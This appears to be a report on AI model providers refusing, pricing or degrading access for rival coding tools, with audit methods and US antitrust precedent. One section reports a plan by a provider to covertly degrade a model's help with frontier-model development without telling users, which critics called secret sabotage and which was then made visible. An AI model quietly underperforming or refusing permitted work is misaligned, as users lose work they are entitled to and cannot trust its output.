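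Wu expected the loss to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to build its own coding product and models. Something like that happened. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February, obtained the right to buy Cursor in April, and released Grok 4.5 with Cursor in July, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Anthropic's refusal may have had little to do with this, since SpaceX had its own obvious reason to buy Cursor. WTOP (2026) quotes SpaceX praising Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers". But if Anthropic hoped its refusal would keep xAI out of coding tools, it didn't work.

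### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor's relations with its suppliers were already awkward before the dispute. IDC (2026), a market research firm, noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both supplied Cursor and competed with it, had influence over its costs and the timing of its releases. According to Newcomer, a technology newsletter, OpenAI was also an early investor in Cursor's maker and had once tried to buy it.

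- **April 2026.** SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it. In June it said that it would buy.
- **August 14.** The purchase closed.
- **August 28.** OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract, proposed November 12 as the shutoff date, and said that Cursor would get no future models, including the forthcoming Astra.
- **November 12.** OpenAI extended the deadline and kept supplying its existing models.
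- **November 30.** SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build. Third-party models stayed in the product, according to IT之家's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026).
- **December 2.** OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build and adds the GPT-6 family, Astra included.

The contract partly explains the timing of the notice. OpenAI said its custom agreement with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, so in late August it had to give notice or lose the right to do so. A supplier in that position has reason to give notice even if it hopes to negotiate new terms. The extension in November is consistent with that, but OpenAI has not said that this was its plan.

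The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, and it was enough for the six weeks of adaptation in the earlier example. Cursor also had earlier warning, because the possible sale had been public since April. Any developer that sells itself to a model company can expect its other suppliers to reconsider supplying it, so the weeks before the sale closes are a good time to test replacements.

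The shutoff never happened, and Cursor's one real loss seems to have been Astra, which OpenAI withheld until the December agreement. Withholding the next model can hurt a developer nearly as much as taking away the current one if the developer's customers mostly pay for the newest models, as Anthropic's do. It also attracts less attention, because nothing in the product stops working.

#### How much of Cursor ran on OpenAI

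The only published figure is from Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, who said on X that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had an interest in making the loss look small. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI answered that token use is not a proxy for revenue or value, according to a news digest on the job site Simplify.

To put numbers on Sottiaux's objection, if OpenAI's models cost Cursor three times as much per token as the others, 5% of the tokens would be about 14% of the spending. OpenAI's share of the difficult work could be higher still if Truell's "traffic" included the small models that complete a line of code as the programmer types. A reasonable guess is that Cursor relied on OpenAI for between 5% and 14% of its business, which would make the cut-off painful but survivable.

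The earlier subscription example gives a rough idea of what OpenAI stood to gain. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 Cursor subscribers depend on OpenAI's models. OpenAI earns $7 a month on each through tokens, or $350 in total, and would earn $12 on each who moved to Codex, so at least 30 of the 50 would have to move for the refusal to be profitable. But developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys at standard prices. If 20 of them did so, and OpenAI still earned $7 on each, only 18 would have to move. Even if all 50 moved to Codex, OpenAI would gain only $250 a month for every 1,000 subscribers, who together pay Cursor $20,000 a month.

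Those sums are too small to explain a public break with a customer of nearly four years, which suggests that OpenAI was either worried about something other than Codex subscriptions or expected longer-term gains from weakening Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) leaned towards the second view in September, arguing that the withdrawal would make Codex more important to developers who wanted OpenAI's strongest models in a tool designed for them, and that OpenAI was willing to give up revenue for this. OpenAI gave up much of that advantage in the new agreement three months later.

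#### What the reversal reveals

OpenAI said that the new agreement strengthens protections for the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams made the agreement possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). If so, the problem in August had a narrower solution than a refusal, though it may not have been ready then.

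The agreement is also consistent with OpenAI simply using the threat of a shutoff to bargain for better terms. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). If SpaceX now pays more per token than Cursor used to, the episode was partly about price, but if it pays the same and has accepted audits or limits on storing outputs, OpenAI's stated concern looks genuine.

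### The clauses that bar competition

Providers also reserve the right to refuse competitors in their standard terms. The 2025 versions differ in how much they forbid.

- Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, unless Anthropic approves.
- OpenAI's business terms bar the use of outputs to develop AI models "that compete with" its products and services. Customers may still use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to train classifiers that they do not sell.
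- Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using it "to develop models that compete with the Services".
- xAI's terms are similar to OpenAI's, according to OpenAI, which made the comparison when it accused xAI of breaking them.

Anthropic's clause covers competing products, while OpenAI's and Google's cover competing models. A startup that builds a coding assistant on Gemini complies with Google's clause as long as it trains no rival model. If it built the same assistant on Claude, it would be competing with Claude Code and, read literally, Anthropic's clause would require it to get approval. Anthropic plainly either approves many such products or ignores the clause. It has sold models to Cursor for years, and after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

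The wide clause therefore matters mainly because Anthropic can choose when to use it. Its scope also grows whenever Anthropic launches a new product. A company selling contract-review software built on Claude had little to worry about in 2025, but when Anthropic released its plugin for lawyers in early 2026, the same software arguably became a competing product. Such a company would be safer with a written approval that names its product and stays valid if Anthropic enters the market.

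State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), an article on a news site, argues that Anthropic had broader grounds for dropping Cursor than OpenAI did. OpenAI relied on a separately negotiated ground, the change of owner, and did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms.

### Weighing the providers' reasons

The most serious stated reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers and so copies some of its abilities without access to its weights. According to IDC, Cursor worried OpenAI in particular because a coding tool collects a large, orderly stream of outputs from real work, including debugging, code review and the use of other software, which is valuable training material. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. After the purchase, one company owned both the stream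 of outputs and a model that could be trained on it.

The worry was therefore reasonable, but it does not fully explain what OpenAI did. OpenAI was willing to leave its existing models in Cursor for 76 days, and later for longer. It was also willing to let developers use their own API keys, although the models' outputs would still have appeared inside SpaceX's software. IDC's answer is that separate keys tie each request to a known customer, which makes copying easier to trace. That is true, but it supports closer monitoring as much as a cut-off.

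OpenAI also complained that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company. A supplier can reasonably consider a new owner's record, but here the record is hard to separate from a personal quarrel. Musk co-founded OpenAI, later sued it, and lost in May 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treated the notice as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A feud can produce a refusal that makes no commercial sense, so the case is a poor guide to how OpenAI would treat other customers.

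OpenAI also cited safety. It said it typically uses custom contracts with large partners such as SpaceX, partly to make sure that an integration is safe at scale. It also said it had a new level of responsibility for making sure customers followed its terms when using Astra, which it rates as a critical cybersecurity risk. Such a concern can justify giving a model to fewer customers, a practice that has to be judged separately by comparing who gets access with who doesn't. But the December agreement widens access to Astra, so safety did not require keeping Cursor out permanently.

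A simpler reading is that providers refuse their rivals, and the record supports this more for rivals in models than for rivals in applications. Of the companies refused, OpenAI and xAI made models themselves, Windsurf was reportedly about to join a company that did, and Cursor had just joined one. Anthropic had kept selling to Cursor for well over a year after launching Claude Code, when Cursor was among its strongest competitors in applications. This fits the earlier calculation that a provider usually loses more on tokens by cutting off an application than it gains in subscriptions. A provider can expect a larger benefit from holding back a company that might take its model customers.

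Anthropic's behaviour towards Windsurf and Cursor shows how much a refusal depends on what the customer's owner can do in return. Anthropic dropped Windsurf over OpenAI's reported interest in buying it, but kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX completed its purchase, even though SpaceX sells a rival model and had already been subject to Anthropic's policy through xAI. IDC suggests that the reason is Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing power. SpaceX can end that supply with 90 days' notice, so it could have answered a refusal with one that cost Anthropic far more. Most developers have no similar way to retaliate.

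Three questions can help distinguish a protective refusal from a hostile one. The first is whether the provider offered a narrower measure before refusing, such as a ban on storing outputs or an outside audit. No such offer to Windsurf is public, and OpenAI's protections for Cursor became public only with the December agreement. The second is whether the provider treats customers that pose the same risk equally, and Anthropic does badly on this. The third is whether the provider starts advertising its own coding tool to the customer's users during the notice period. If it does, its stated reason deserves less trust.

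### How far four cases can be taken

The public record is probably a biased sample. Windsurf and Cursor were famous, so their chief executives could announce a refusal to a large audience. A ten-person startup that lost its API account, or accepted a worse contract to avoid losing it, would be unlikely to make the news. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often providers refuse customers, and no evidence of how often the threat of refusal is enough to make a customer accept worse terms.

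All four also involve coding, where customers are unusually well placed to cope because programmers know how to paste an API key into a settings page. Lawyers or nurses whose software lost its model would have to wait for the vendor to fix it, and the vendor might first need to repeat its accuracy tests or get a hospital's approval. The notice period that was adequate for Cursor could be much too short in law or health care.

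Every customer had another strong model available, so none of these cases shows how much harm a refusal would do if it came from the only suitable supplier, which would be a full bottleneck. The closest case was Cursor, which did not have Astra but still offered Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The Cursor case offers one piece of evidence on Brookings's worry that the few large providers might all refuse the same developer. When OpenAI gave notice, Anthropic offered more capacity. Ordover and colleagues would predict a higher price once a competing supplier withdraws, but Cursor's discounts are private, so whether Anthropic also charged more is unknown. Anthropic depended on Cursor's owner at the time, so a developer without a powerful parent might not get the same offer.

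## Detecting unequal terms in price, quality and model access

When a provider refuses to supply a rival application, users notice because the application loses a model. They are much less likely to notice if the provider charges the rival more than it charges itself, serves it more slowly or gives it a new model late. As the arithmetic of exclusion showed, such terms can be profitable when a refusal would not be. Price, quality and model access each need a different test, and outsiders can run part of each one.

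### Testing for a margin squeeze

In a margin squeeze, a provider sets the price of its model so close to the price of its own application that an equally efficient rival cannot earn a profit. The usual check is the imputation test. The analyst charges the provider's own application the API price for every token its users consume, adds the application's other costs, and asks whether it would still make money:

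imputed profit = subscription price − tokens at the API price − other costs.

The one-hour coding session from the earlier example uses 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them from the cache, and 15,000 output tokens. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate. The session therefore costs 35.6 cents on Opus 5.5 and 71.2 cents on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's plans for individuals have cost $20, $100 and $200 a month. If hosting costs $1 per user, a plan stops covering its API bill after this many sessions a month:

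| Monthly plan | Sessions on Opus 5.5 | Sessions on Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 53 | 26 |
| $100 | 278 | 139 |
| $200 | 558 | 279 |

Suppose a programmer on the $20 plan runs 60 Opus sessions a month. A rival that charged $20 would pay $21.36 for tokens at the API price and $1 for hosting, and lose $2.36. If half the API price is margin, Anthropic would spend $10.68 on the same tokens and $1 on hosting, and earn $8.32. A squeeze can therefore hurt a rival even when the provider sells nothing below cost.

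Anthropic would have earned $10.68 by selling those tokens to an independent tool, $2.36 more than it earns from its own subscriber. The rival's loss is the same amount because a plan fails the imputation test exactly when the provider would earn more by selling the same tokens to a rival. A failure therefore means that the provider is giving up profit, and the analyst has to ask why.

One innocent reason for the plan to fail the test is that a flat fee encourages use. At API rates, the programmer might have bought only 30 sessions, which would have earned Anthropic $5.34, so the plan can still be more profitable.

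The result also depends on which subscribers the analyst counts. Suppose 80 of 100 subscribers run 10 sessions a month and the other 20 run 100. Their tokens cost $997 at API prices and hosting costs $100, while the plans bring in $2,000, so the application passes easily. A rival that attracted only the 20 heavy users would take in $400 and spend $732. Independent coding tools probably do attract heavy users, so it is worth running the test twice, on all subscribers and on the kind of customer that rivals compete for. Testing only the heaviest users would show a squeeze in nearly any flat-rate plan.

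An outsider who works from list prices can find a squeeze that does not exist, because the rival may have a private discount. In the 60-session example, an 11% discount on tokens is enough for the rival to break even. A squeeze does little harm if the rival's customers would accept another model. The rival would make more than $8 a month from the same programmer on Sonnet 5.5, which has half the token price of Opus.

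#### The January 2026 block

In January 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions in outside coding tools. Until then, a programmer could pay Anthropic a flat monthly fee and use the subscription in an independent tool, whose developer did not have to pay for the tokens. After the block, Claude Code users still paid the flat fee, but users of outside tools had to pay API rates. For 60 Opus sessions a month, the subscription costs $20 and the API costs $21.36. For 200 sessions, the API would cost $71.20, while the subscription would still cost $20 if its limits allowed that many.

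The price of the same tokens now depends on whose application sends them. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a flat fee works only if light users pay for heavy ones, and that tools that run agents overnight attract heavy users. It can also design Claude Code to reuse cached text, which it cannot do for other companies' software. But Anthropic's plans already have weekly limits, and a limit on tokens restrains heavy use in any application. Anthropic might answer that it sets those limits assuming few subscribers will reach them. Its usage records from before the block would settle this by showing whether subscribers in outside tools used much more than Claude Code's heavy users.

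The answer can change within weeks, as it did when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, API customers paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic planned to include the model in its flat plans at no extra cost until June 22, and then to require usage credits, but a government order interrupted the offer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, under the revised terms, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limits on Fable until July 7 and would then need credits. The flat plans included Fable for about ten days in all, while a rival would have paid 89 cents for the example session. Such a short offer is unlikely to drive anyone out of business, but it could if it lasted a year.

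An outsider can put an upper limit on the squeeze by buying a plan, using it up to its weekly limit and pricing the tokens used at API rates. Only the provider knows how much the average subscriber uses, so a regulator would have to ask for that figure.

### When a provider would give rivals worse service

Providers publish their prices, but nobody publishes a comparison of the service a provider gives its own application and the service it gives rivals. Theory can suggest where to look for differences. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells model access and also runs an application. The provider chooses one quality of service, between 0 and 1, for itself and another for its rivals. Quality covers speed, reliability, the length of input allowed and access to features. The cost of service rises with the square of its quality.

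The result needs six quantities:

- *a* is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service.
- *m* is the provider's profit margin on its own application.
- *S* is the market share of the provider's application, and *s* is the share of each rival.
- *c* sets how quickly the cost of quality rises.
- *R* is the API revenue at stake: the API price, times the chance that a rival builds on the provider, times how strongly that chance responds to quality.

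The provider improves its own service until the last bit of improvement costs as much as it brings in:

a × m × S × (1 − S) = c × (own quality).

The left side is the profit from the extra customers. The term S × (1 − S) comes from a standard model of consumer choice, in which a small improvement wins the most customers when the application has half the market.

Better service for a rival has two effects on the provider's income. It makes the rival more likely to build on the provider and pay for tokens, and it takes customers from the provider's own application. The provider improves the rival's service until the difference between the two equals the cost:

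R ÷ (rival's quality) − a × m × S × s = c × (rival's quality).

Dividing both equations by c and subtracting the second from the first gives the gap:

gap = [a × m × S × (1 − S + s) − R ÷ (rival's quality)] ÷ c.

A larger downstream margin m widens the gap, because each customer taken from a rival is worth more. A higher API price narrows it, because the provider loses more token revenue with each rival that leaves. The gap is also narrower when rivals leave readily, which Besanson defines to include closing down, switching providers and moving part of the work elsewhere.

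In a made-up case, a = 0.8, m = 2, S = 0.5, s = 0.1, c = 1 and R = 0.056, and the market shares stay fixed.

| Case | Own quality | Rival's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| API price doubled | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rivals respond twice as strongly to quality | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Downstream margin halved | 0.20 | 0.22 | none |

Falling token prices therefore increase the temptation to discriminate, but, as with refusals, less so when prices fall because developers have better alternatives.

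#### What the calibration can support

Besanson put figures from April 2026 into the model, which implied a gap of about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Anthropic's gap was small because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and the API, so it would have lost more by serving developers poorly than its chatbot could have gained. Besanson gave no figure for Anthropic's coding tools. He thought a gap could emerge there as Claude Code grew, but he knew of no public evidence of preferential treatment there.

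Nobody has measured any of these gaps. Besanson's model has a single provider, so it represents a developer's ability to move to Claude or Gemini only through R. Besanson set many of the inputs by judgement, including the cost of quality and the rivals' response to it, and chose them so that the gaps would fall between 0 and 0.3.

The published inputs do not produce the published gaps either. S × (1 − S) cannot exceed a quarter, so with c set to 1, as in the paper, the provider's own quality cannot exceed a × m ÷ 4. That limit is 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.08 for Google and 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.09, for OpenAI. A rival's quality cannot fall below zero, so the gap cannot exceed these limits, and the published gaps of 0.27 and 0.20 are impossible. With the paper's other baseline values, the second equation gives rivals a quality of about 0.19, which is higher than the provider would give itself.

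The ranking has a similar weakness. If OpenAI and Google have equal market shares, the formula gives a larger gap at OpenAI, because OpenAI's a × m is higher. Besanson ranks Google first because he also weighs how many products each company owns, which is not in the formula. A company with a search engine, a browser and an office suite plausibly does have more to gain, but the ranking is his judgement. So is his estimate that discrimination costs users about $66 billion a year, which assumes a loss of $8 to $25 per user.

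The direction of each effect is more useful because it does not depend on those inputs. An auditor with limited time should start where the provider's own application earns a high margin, tokens are cheap and developers would struggle to leave.

### Keeping the best model back

A provider can also give rivals good service on an inferior model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners because it considered the model too capable at hacking for general release. The partners were part of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

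Besanson measures such restrictions by multiplying the available model's shortfall, as a share of the restricted model's score, by the share of paying customers the provider excludes. He put the shortfall on cybersecurity tests at 25% to 40% and the excluded share at 95%, which gives 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which he would start asking questions. He argues that the advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, but another company could end it sooner by releasing an equally good one. His excluded share also counts all customers alike, although excluding a hospital is no evidence that Anthropic was harming a rival.

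A safety reason and a commercial one can produce the same restriction, so an outsider has to look at the details.

*Does the restriction match the danger?* The April restriction covered much more than hacking. Mythos Preview scored 77.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, while Claude Opus 4.8, which became available to everyone later, scored 69.2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers of coding tools went without a better programming model because it was also good at breaking into computers.

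The restrictions in the June release matched the danger more closely. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has filters that pass requests on certain subjects to Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable scored 80.0 and Mythos 80.3. On Terminal-Bench, which includes more work that resembles hacking, Fable scored 84.3 and Mythos 88.0, and the filters interrupted about a fifth of Fable's attempts. Fable was still a worse model for a security company, but it was nearly the same as Mythos for most coding tools.

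One way to test whether a provider limited access to a model for commercial reasons is to check whether competitors with the same need got in. Anthropic's Glasswing partners included Google and Microsoft, which both sell or resell rival models, and this is good evidence against a commercial motive. Smaller security companies that don't compete with Anthropic had to apply later, so the partner list may have favoured large companies.

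One test of a restriction on model access is whether the provider said what would end it and kept its word. In April Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and it did so about two months later. A restriction with no stated end, or with conditions that change whenever a rival is about to meet them, would look much worse.

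*Do the provider's own products get the model first?* A provider would struggle to defend withholding a model from API customers as too dangerous if it sold the same model to subscribers of its own application. Fable 5 reached Anthropic's API and its applications on the same day. Anthropic's engineers had already used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, an advantage that any company has with its own new product.

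Some terms apply equally to every application but place a greater burden on those that compete with the model provider. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from other companies' applications. It promises to use the data only for safety and not to train models, but companies whose applications compete with Anthropic's must still let a competitor store their customers' requests.

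#### The June 2026 limits on building language models

Fable 5's original system card also described limits on help with developing frontier language models, such as building training software or designing AI chips. Anthropic's competitors had more reason to dislike this restriction. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage. Anthropic notified users when its hacking and biology filters intervened, but not when it applied these limits. It would make answers less useful by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

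Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI development, the company with the best model should stop using it for its own research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic instead kept using its model for research while restricting others' use.

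Anthropic apologised and changed course within two days. It explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Anthropic's own applications now visibly send flagged requests to an Opus model, while the API refuses them and gives a reason.

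Anthropic removed the secrecy but kept the restriction. In the revised system card, it says the restriction is meant to avoid speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It had published this concern in February, and says it is unsure how severe the risk is. It adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that filters stop the people most willing to break that rule.

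There are signs of a commercial motive too. In a heading later in the document, Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". It announced trusted-access programmes for security and biology researchers but none for model developers with good safeguards, who would have been the natural exception if safety were the only concern. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic may have had a little of both motives and considers the restriction legitimate anyway. The episode fits the pattern of the refusals, in which providers acted against rival model makers more readily than against rival applications.

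Most application developers never ask for help with training a frontier model, so the limits hardly affected them. Still, the method shows that a provider can lower the quality of selected answers without changing the model's price or name. Anthropic wrote that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. An audit that measured only speed and errors could have missed the limits.

### Designing an audit

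*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026), a short companion essay to the model, proposes sending the same requests through the provider's own application and through the API, with the same region, load and contract tier, and comparing the results. Any lasting difference of more than 15% over seven days, either in response times for the slowest requests or in refused requests, would prompt an investigation unless the provider had documented an objective reason.

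The comparison is harder than it sounds, because the provider's application adds its own instructions, searches and stored text before the model sees a request. Comparing three set-ups helps to separate the model service from the software around it:

1. the provider's application on a subscription,
2. the same application on an API key,
3. an independent application on an API key.

Claude Code, for example, works with either a subscription or an API key. Set-ups 1 and 2 use identical software, so any difference between them comes from how the provider treats the two channels. A difference between set-ups 2 and 3 may only mean that one company wrote a better application, unless the provider's software has features that the API does not offer.

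| Measure | Possible sign of unequal terms | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: the median, and the slowest 5% and 1% | API users wait longer at the same hour | The provider's application runs closer to the model or reuses stored text |
| Errors and timeouts | More requests fail through the API | Different default settings for safety filters |
| Usage limits | The provider's own users get more capacity for the same money | Contract size, checks against abuse |
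| Features and release dates | Longer inputs, tools or new models reach the provider's application first | A short public test before general release |
| Answers | The same tasks succeed less often | Different instructions or search results |

An auditor could easily misread the effects of safety filters. When Fable's filters catch a request in Anthropic's own chatbot, Opus answers it automatically. The API refuses the request by default, and developers must switch on the fallback or write their own. An auditor who tested security-related coding tasks with the default setting would find that Anthropic's application finished tasks that an independent one could not. The default is bad for rivals, but it is weak evidence of an attempt to exclude them, because Anthropic documents the difference and developers can remove it with a setting.

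#### How many requests to send

If the API fails on 2% of requests and the provider's own channel fails on 1%, an auditor needs about 2,300 requests per channel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing the slowest responses takes more requests. A thousand requests include only ten in the slowest 1%, so a 15% difference in their response times could easily be chance, while 10,000 requests give the auditor a hundred to compare.

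Answer quality costs more to check. If one channel completes 50% of a set of coding tasks and the other 45%, an auditor who gives each channel different tasks needs about 1,560 per channel to detect the difference. Giving both channels the same tasks cuts that to roughly 625, assuming that one channel succeeds where the other fails on a fifth of the tasks. At the $6.72 that Fable 5.2 averaged on difficult coding tasks, 625 tasks would cost about $4,200 per channel, which a medium-sized developer or a trade association could afford.

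A random sample is unlikely to catch a narrow restriction. If a limit affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated for its hidden restriction, 1,000 random requests have a 74% chance of including no affected request. The auditor has to guess which requests a provider might treat differently and send many of those. For a developer, the obvious candidates are tasks on which its product competes with the provider's. The auditor should also use ordinary customer accounts, so that the provider cannot give it special treatment.

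#### Repeating the test over time

Besanson's model also covers a provider that treats everyone equally while developers are still building, then lowers quality for rivals until they are only slightly better off staying than switching. A single audit in the early period would find nothing wrong. Weekly tests on the same tasks would show the decline, but they would also pick up many other changes. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists several other possible causes, including a shortage of capacity during a training run and changes in what users were asking for. A decline that also affects Claude Code is not discrimination, so the auditor has to test both Claude Code and rivals' access every time.

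Governments can interrupt access too. On June 12, 2026, the United States imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer whose Claude-based product failed in June could have mistaken the suspension for unequal treatment, but Anthropic's own applications also lost the models.

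### When capacity is short

A shortage of computing power is the explanation for unequal terms that an outsider will find hardest to check. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the same difficulty with the supply of chips, one step up the supply chain. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply, invest in and compete with AI developers, so they face the same conflict of interest as a model provider with its own applications.

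One cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this was driving hoarding. In 2023, one wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed chips in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. Some developers waited months to rent chips that year. The staff listed as something to watch whether cloud companies might hold back chips from developers other than their partners, but did not find that this had happened. They also did not know whether the shortage had eased since.

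The documents support at least as well the ordinary explanation that a supplier with too few chips prefers customers who sign long contracts, whether or not it owns part of them. A startup could not detect this from the list price, because it could not buy at any price. In a shortage, waiting times and the share of each request that the supplier grants are better measures. A regulator could compare partners with other customers of similar size and contract length, and any remaining difference would be hard to explain by commitment alone. The same comparison would work for the usage limits that a model provider sets for developers, some of whom compete with it.

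The documents also show how a strong buyer avoids unequal terms. At least one partnership effectively required the model provider to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API. The provider could not release a new model on its own service first, or offer substantially better models there to attract customers. One cloud company had asked for equal release dates, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing. A small developer is unlikely to win such a contract, but it can benefit from one by buying models through a cloud company that has one. As the staff described it, the clause compares the cloud with the provider's API, so a developer should ask whether it also covers the provider's own applications.

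## Applying United States antitrust law

A developer that sues a provider for cutting off access to its model will usually rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. Having a monopoly is legal, but gaining or keeping one by excluding rivals is not. A judge would ask whether the provider has monopoly power in a properly defined market, whether it had a duty to deal with the developer, whether its conduct excluded competition, and whether it had a legitimate business reason for it.

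### Monopoly power

Courts often infer monopoly power from a high and lasting market share. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was too little. Judges still use similar thresholds. Anthropic had 55% of enterprise API spending in Menlo's 2026 survey, while OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending in the Andreessen Horowitz survey. Either share would fall short of a clear monopoly, and the leading company differs between the two surveys.

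A market share of about 55% can support a claim of attempted monopolisation. The developer must prove exclusionary conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. That probability is hard to show in a market where OpenAI's estimated share halved within two years.

Defining the market more narrowly doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence on substitutes suggested that the market was closed models as a group, and several companies sell those. American courts have mostly refused to treat a few large companies as sharing a monopoly under section 2. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each refused the same developer for its own reasons, none would be a monopolist. Section 1 of the Act covers joint action, but the developer would have to prove an agreement. The situation that worries Brookings, in which every large provider turns the same developer away, could therefore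 be legal.

The provider's monopoly power may also have to last until trial. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Meta because the agency had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. A developer seeking damages can rely on the provider's position when it refused access, but one that wants its access back will probably have to show that the provider is still dominant at trial, which may be years and several model releases later.

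### Cases in which courts ordered access

A company may generally choose its customers. The Supreme Court set out this rule in the *Colgate* case of 1919, with an exception for companies that aim to create or keep a monopoly. *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 Justice Department report, reviews the cases that fall under the exception. In one of the earliest, Kodak's position resembled that of a model provider. Kodak opened its own photography shops and then refused to sell to an independent dealer at the usual trade discount. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that there was enough evidence for a jury to find illegal monopolisation.

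The most far-reaching order came earlier, in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, but none ran through it. The Mississippi blocked the way from the east, and hills left little room for tracks from the west, so trains could reach the city only over shared bridges, ferries and connecting lines. Three independent systems provided these until the financier Jay Gould and a group of railways combined them, beginning in 1889. By the time of the lawsuit, fourteen railways owned the combined system, and any other railway needed their unanimous consent to join.

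The Supreme Court held that the combination was illegal because the other railways had to use it and had no say in running it. It stressed that St. Louis was an extraordinary case, since a railway shut out of terminals elsewhere could usually build its own. The Court let the combination survive if it changed its terms:

- Any railway, existing or future, could become a joint owner on equal terms.
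- A railway that didn't want to be an owner could use the terminals at as nearly as possible the same cost and quality as the owners.
- The owners no longer had to send all their own traffic through the terminals.
- The company had to end special charges and billing practices that penalised traffic crossing the river.
- Disputes over access went to the federal district court, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, kept its power over rates.

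If the owners failed to agree on such a plan, the Court would order a break-up. In its final decree of 1914, the federal court for the Eastern District of Missouri added that it could admit a railway immediately, in return for a financial guarantee, while a dispute was still pending. A developer cut off at short notice would need similar interim access. The Supreme Court modified the decree in 1915, and in 1924 it held that judges should generally not rule on whether a rate was reasonable before the Interstate Commerce Commission had considered it. No agency could review model prices in this way.

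*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) involved a single company rather than a group. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in 465 of the 510 towns in its area, under franchises lasting 10 to 20 years. When their franchises ended, four towns voted to run their own local systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, had to build its own generating plant, while Hankinson, North Dakota, renewed its franchise.

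The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that these refusals violated section 2, because Otter Tail had no engineering reason for them and was using its transmission lines to protect its retail monopoly. Otter Tail argued that more and more towns would leave if it had to help them. The majority answered that a company should protect itself through better service and lower costs. The dissenters thought that a regulated natural monopoly should answer to its regulator, not to antitrust courts.

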